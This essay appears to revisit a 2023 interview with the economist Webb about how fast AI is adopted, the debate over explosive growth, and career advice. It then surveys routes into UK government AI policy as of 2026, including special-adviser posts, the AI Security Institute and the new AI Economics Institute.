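He expected language models to spread faster than this. Early personal computers were of little use until somebody wrote a program people wanted. The first big one was VisiCalc, a spreadsheet released in 1979. A language model can write emails, code and marketing copy from the day it comes out. It is also very cheap to try, because the developer has already paid for the training. A self-employed person can therefore benefit without the scale AT&T needed. Models can also make it cheaper to replace old software. Webb mentioned an Australian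 bank that had spent more than a billion dollars upgrading its computer systems, partly because few programmers still know the languages old banking systems use.

But he also expected people to slow adoption. Doctors and lawyers have powerful professional bodies, which help decide who may practise and will want to keep a human involved. Companies are liable for their mistakes, so an error rate that wouldn't bother a novelist could stop a bank from using a model. If a technology has a large one-off adoption cost and keeps improving, it can make sense to wait for a better version while competitors make the early mistakes.

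Measured by simple use, language models have spread much faster than the 30-year baseline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys that found adoption among American workers approaching 50%. Companies are further behind, with 25% of American firms using AI according to CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of Goldman's figures. But asking a chatbot for help is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors. Frank and colleagues cite Danish research that found no measurable change in earnings at workplaces where almost everyone uses chatbots. Webb had explained this with an example from Brynjolfsson, that nobody invented the digital watch by replacing each cog with a digital cog. The large gains come when firms redesign the work, and few seem to have done so yet.

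Webb asked Rodriguez whether it would be legal in ten years for a language model to prescribe a prescription-only drug. Webb thought the models were already good enough and that the doctors' lobby would be the obstacle, but he made no firm prediction. In January 2026, less than three years later, Utah began a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions.

The pilot doesn't settle Webb's question, because renewing a drug a patient already takes is a smaller step than choosing a new one. But it began less than three years into his ten, which is some evidence against his confidence that interest groups would hold back change "for a pretty long time".

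### The disagreement over explosive growth

Webb's views on adoption put him between two camps on economic growth. He said the leading academic economists on a regular survey panel mostly expected AI to have little effect on GDP in the near future. They expected AI to follow the pattern of computers, which had changed the economy over several decades without producing a dramatic jump in growth. Webb thought they had paid too little attention to how language models differ from earlier technologies. He said the existing models could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if developers never trained one larger than GPT-4.

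Tom Davidson, a researcher who had modelled how AI might cause explosive growth, was in the other camp. In rich countries, growth depends heavily on new ideas. If AI can do the research, ideas arrive faster and raise output, which pays for more AI and still more ideas. Growth might then reach around 30% a year. At that rate an economy doubles in less than three years, compared with 35 years at 2%.

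Webb agreed that AI would speed up research, but he objected that an idea adds nothing to output until people use it, and he said Davidson's model left out all the people who get in the way. Rodriguez suggested that Davidson, who wasn't there, might say such bottlenecks delay growth but don't last, because reluctant workers change their minds within five or ten years, or retire. Webb replied that AI would have produced many more inventions by then, and each would need a new set of people to accept it.

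This reply is weaker than it sounds, because a fixed delay in adopting inventions would postpone explosive growth but not prevent it. If people took exactly 20 years to adopt every invention, output this year would depend on the ideas of 20 years ago, so explosive growth in ideas would still lead to explosive growth in output 20 years later. Slow adoption could prevent explosive growth only if there were a limit on how much change an economy can absorb in a year.

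Webb made a better argument of this kind later in the interview. Adopting a technology takes money and labour, and people still want to eat and fly while firms make the change, so "you can only take so many planks out of your boats" at once. A believer in explosive growth could answer that AI and robots would do much of this work, raising the limit on how much firms could change at once. Webb admitted that he and Davidson could go on for ever, one naming bottlenecks and the other dismissing them. He thought growth of 30% a year was unlikely to continue indefinitely, but he wouldn't rule anything out.

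So far, the evidence looks more like what the sceptical economists expected. CFi.CN, summarising Goldman's figures, reports that American investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022. It describes AI's effect to date as a construction boom rather than an upheaval in productivity. Wilkins also says there is little evidence of productivity gains in the workplace.

However, a building boom is little evidence for or against Davidson's argument, which is about what happens once AI does much of the world's research. GDP figures would also be slow to show such a change. Webb compared economic statistics to a rear-view mirror and expected a really big change to show up in many other places first.

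## The interview's career advice, and routes into UK government AI policy in 2026

Webb's advice in the 2023 interview was mostly for anyone planning a career, and he gave it when GPT-4 was only a few months old. He told Rodriguez and colleagues that people in any field, including government, who also knew about AI in real detail would have a "rare and valuable skill set". He did not explain how economists could get a government post, and this was the closest he came.

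### What Webb advised

Webb wanted people to go through the tasks in their own line of work one at a time, ask what a model could do with each, and then think about how to rearrange the whole process. He wanted them to think just as hard about what could go wrong. An economist working on welfare benefits, for example, might work out which steps in assessing a claim a model could take over, and how a wrong answer could harm the claimant. Webb reckoned that 90% of people wouldn't think very hard about AI when planning their careers, so anyone who did would be in the top 10%.

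He also told people to use models to learn faster, both about a subject and about jobs they had never done. He had asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to pretend to be a management consultant and say honestly whether it loved the job. Its answer described "mixed feelings" and listed pros and cons. Such an answer summarizes what people have written about consulting rather than first-hand experience, but Webb claimed only that it was better than a student's first guess.

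Webb thought cautious people should choose a heavily regulated profession such as medicine, where professional bodies would slow any change. He said many more young people should be willing to take risks, and that those who were should go where AI was changing the most.

Webb advised people in any industry to add something fairly rare to what a model can do. He imagined a world without medical regulation, in which a model diagnoses and prescribes better than a family doctor. The doctor's job would then be mostly to make patients feel cared for. Demand for that would be huge, but plenty of people can do it, so it wouldn't pay much.

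He therefore recommended combining technical and social skills, and cited a study by David Deming, an economist at Harvard. As Webb described it, Deming sorted occupations into four groups, by whether they needed high or low levels of technical and social skills, and compared their wages over roughly 30 years. Only the occupations that needed high levels of both had outstanding wage growth. Growth was about average in those that needed just one, and lower in those that needed neither.

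The study compares occupations, so it doesn't show that a shy statistician would earn more after a course in public speaking. It also covers decades in which technical skill was scarce. If a model supplies the technical skill, as in Webb's example of the family doctor, the person is left with the social skills, which Webb expected to pay badly. The combination keeps its value only if people still need technical knowledge to tell when the model is wrong.

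Webb's other suggestions covered things he thought a model couldn't supply. Bankers, lawyers and venture capitalists depend on trust they build in person, and an investigative journalist needs a source who will reveal something they shouldn't. He said people starting work rarely appreciate how much a professional network matters, and that he hadn't either.

He also told people to build up knowledge that isn't public, for example by interviewing a product's users or talking to politicians about what they really care about in some area of regulation.

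Finally, they should learn to direct AI systems, because a researcher or lawyer would soon have the equivalent of thousands of assistants. Software would standardise routine work, but somebody would have to decide what to ask about a new problem and how to check the answers. Webb said his patent paper would have taken perhaps a third or a fifth of the time with GPT-4.

### The advice since AI agents arrived

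Webb began his case for networks by noting that Claude couldn't send an email on a user's behalf or introduce anyone to an expert. That is out of date, because AI agents can now write to strangers, chase replies and arrange meetings. They can also work on a task for hours without help.

AI agents weaken the interview's career advice where its value came from doing the legwork. A long list of contacts is less useful when an agent can find the right 50 people and write to all of them. Conducting user interviews yourself is also less valuable when an agent can hold hundreds of them by text or voice.

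The argument about trust still holds, and is probably stronger. A minister's office that receives hundreds of well-written messages from AI agents has more reason to rely on a colleague who says somebody is worth meeting. Politicians confide in people they trust to keep a confidence, and better emails don't create that trust. But advisers often can't put what they learn in confidence into a commercial AI model, so private knowledge and AI tools are harder to combine than Webb's advice suggests.

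Using a model to learn is still sensible, but it no longer puts anyone ahead. Now that so many people use AI at work, being in the "top 10%" takes much more expertise than it did in 2023.

The advice to learn to direct AI systems has held up best. It was mostly a prediction in 2023, and it now describes ordinary work for many programmers and researchers. An economist can have a model run 50 versions of an analysis in an afternoon, and the hard part is knowing which one answers the question. Models can also catch many errors, so the economist's advantage in judging the results may not last.

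People acquire that judgement partly by doing entry-level work. A senior lawyer, for example, can check a paralegal's work partly because she once did it herself. The American payroll data suggest that employers have been cutting back on this kind of job. Webb's advice to young people to go where AI is changing the most works only if somebody there will hire them, which is now less certain than he made it sound.

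### What his own path suggests

An economist can draw some further lessons from Webb's career, but each is an inference from one person who got into government. His career can't show how many others did the same things and didn't get in.

Webb chose a policy question early. By the time he joined the Treasury in 2020, he had been working on AI for about six years, which few economists had done. The choice looks good in hindsight because AI turned out to matter. An economist who had spent those years on a technology that fizzled out would have been much less useful.

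He also produced results that officials could use. Brookings could put his patent scores directly into a report. It is not known whether anybody at the Treasury had read the paper before hiring him.

Webb's time at DeepMind showed him what AI researchers expected. In *Meet The Tech Insiders Advising UK Politicians*, Crowther reported in June 2026 that Dex Hunter-Torricke, DeepMind's former head of communications, had since joined the Treasury's board as a non-executive director to advise the then Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, on AI. Two such different cases suggest that working at an AI company helps people get noticed, but they can't show whether the knowledge or the company's name made the difference.

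Webb's own route was a political appointment with a wide brief. It exposed him to visas, universities and research funding, which all affect AI and which he might not have seen in a specialist post, but it left him less time for AI itself. His path isn't evidence that he changed AI policy, and he left because he thought he could do more from outside government.

### A rearranged government

An economist who wants to follow Webb into government will find its departments reorganised. In July 2026, Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created in 2023. Under the government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister. Science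 and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and digital government went to the culture department.

Kanishka Narayan, a former venture capitalist, became the first minister of state with a brief devoted to AI. He attends Cabinet but isn't a full member. Dods Political Intelligence pointed out in *Kanishka Narayan* that more senior ministers control the budgets of both departments he works in.

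Narayan also leads a new AI Taskforce. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the taskforce reports to him and to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service, while its chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the Prime Minister. In August the government put a director general, Ollie Ilott, in charge of the taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). It isn't obvious which of these people an economist would need to persuade.

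In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called the break-up a mistake. Her best argument is that DSIT could consider AI alongside computing infrastructure and digital government, which now belong to other departments. The change does bring AI policy closer to the Prime Minister. That helps with decisions only he can make, but an economist studying AI and jobs will mostly need data and money from departments further from him.

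### Special advisers

Webb's own route, as a special adviser, is the hardest to plan for. Cabinet ministers choose their special advisers and the Prime Minister approves them, as the Institute for Government's *Special advisers* explains. Ministers rarely advertise the posts and often find people by word of mouth. In January 2020, however, Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, used a blog post to invite people to send him their CVs. Webb started two months later, but nothing links him to that appeal.

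Britain had 159 special advisers on 31 March 2026, with salaries from £47,525 to £160,000, according to the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2026* (2026). Three of Reeves's eight advisers belonged to her Council of Economic Advisers, and their jobs are probably the nearest recent equivalent of Webb's. Advisers can't manage public money or exercise legal powers, and since December 2023 new ones have had to pass a probation period.

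The appointment ends automatically when the minister leaves that office, or after a general election. Keir Starmer had 54 advisers in March. Any still in post when he stopped being Prime Minister lost their jobs, though another minister could rehire them. The Institute for Government puts the usual severance pay at three to six months' salary.

Powerful friends don't guarantee a job either. Burnham's allies had boasted of recruiting highly regarded economists, but Alencar and Lyon (2026), in *Where are Andy Burnham's economic advisers?*, found in August that the roles had not been formalised. In October, EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* summarised a Guardian report that he was looking for one adviser on growth and another on AI, including its effect on graduate jobs. The AI post would have suited Webb well in 2020.

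### Expert advisers and the AI Security Institute

An expert can also advise ministers as a civil servant. In March 2026 DSIT appointed Henry de Zoete as its part-time adviser on AI and investment. He had been a Conservative special adviser and later Sunak's adviser on AI (Trendall, 2026, *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*), so a Labour government was willing to hire someone who had worked for the Conservatives.

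The department said it had followed the recruitment rules, but wouldn't disclose de Zoete's hours or pay, or whether it had advertised the post. It announced no fixed term. Four months later the department no longer existed, and it is unclear what happened to the job. A civil servant must be politically impartial, and de Zoete, who has invested in more than a hundred start-ups, presumably also has to avoid conflicts of interest. He is an entrepreneur, so his case is weak evidence of an economist's chances.

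Jade Leung reached a similar position through technical work. She was chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute when the government made her the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025. She kept her job at the institute, split her time between the two roles, and reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). She isn't on the March 2026 list of special advisers, and she stayed when Burnham took over, whereas a special adviser to Starmer would not have stayed automatically.

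Leung gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office, which promised a new AI adviser "in due course" (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The post that Burnham was trying to fill in October may be the same one. It is unclear whether anyone holds it now.

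There are also less senior ways into this work. While Leung was adviser, Jobsgopublic's *Private Secretary* listing advertised a civil service job supporting her, with a salary of £44,195 to £48,620. The AI Security Institute also does some economic research. Its *AI and the future of work* describes a pilot study of how much AI models raise productivity on common tasks, using a sample meant to represent the British workforce.

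### Civil service economists and the AI Economics Institute

Most government economists belong to the Government Economic Service, their professional body within the civil service. Departments recruit through open competition, the jobs are usually permanent, and a change of minister doesn't end them. In return, economists must serve whichever party is in power and leave the decisions to ministers.

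The service's head, Brian Bell, came from outside. He was a professor at King's College London and chaired the government's advisory committee on migration before becoming the Treasury's chief economic adviser in March 2026, according to the UK government's *New Chief Economic Advisor to the Treasury appointed*. In less senior roles, specialist knowledge of AI may matter less than Webb suggested. In May, Almost Hired (2026) reposted an advert for a DSIT analyst to build statistical models of AI adoption. The job didn't require experience of working in AI.

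The newest route into UK government AI policy is the AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and DSIT launched on 8 June 2026. It provides evidence but does not set policy. It absorbed a unit on AI and the future of work that was less than six months old. Its chair is Simon Johnson, who won the Nobel prize in economics. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026), it will have a mix of civil servants and outside researchers, including economists. More than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI.

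The institute has plenty to do. PoliticsHome reported that the employment minister, Diana Johnson, said the work and pensions department had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment. The institute's prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), treats exposure scores like Webb's as useful for finding where AI may matter most, but calls for evidence on how firms use it. It also calls for research on how far forecasts depend on assumptions about demand and about workers moving between jobs. Webb's optimism rests on the same assumptions. These questions are a reasonable starting point for an economist choosing a research topic now.

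Jobsgopublic's *Director, AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* required the institute's first director to have a deep understanding of AI and economic policy, and experience of working with a finance ministry or running complex economic policy at a senior level. The salary was £105,000 to £162,500. The successful candidate would have to pass security vetting and agree to stay for at least three years, though the contract wouldn't enforce this. Webb himself spent a little over two years at the Treasury.

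Applications closed on 3 August, less than two weeks after the government published its plan to break up DSIT, one of the AI Economics Institute's two parent bodies. The plan set out where the AI Security Institute would move but didn't mention the AI Economics Institute, so anyone considering a job there has reason to ask which department will now pay for it.
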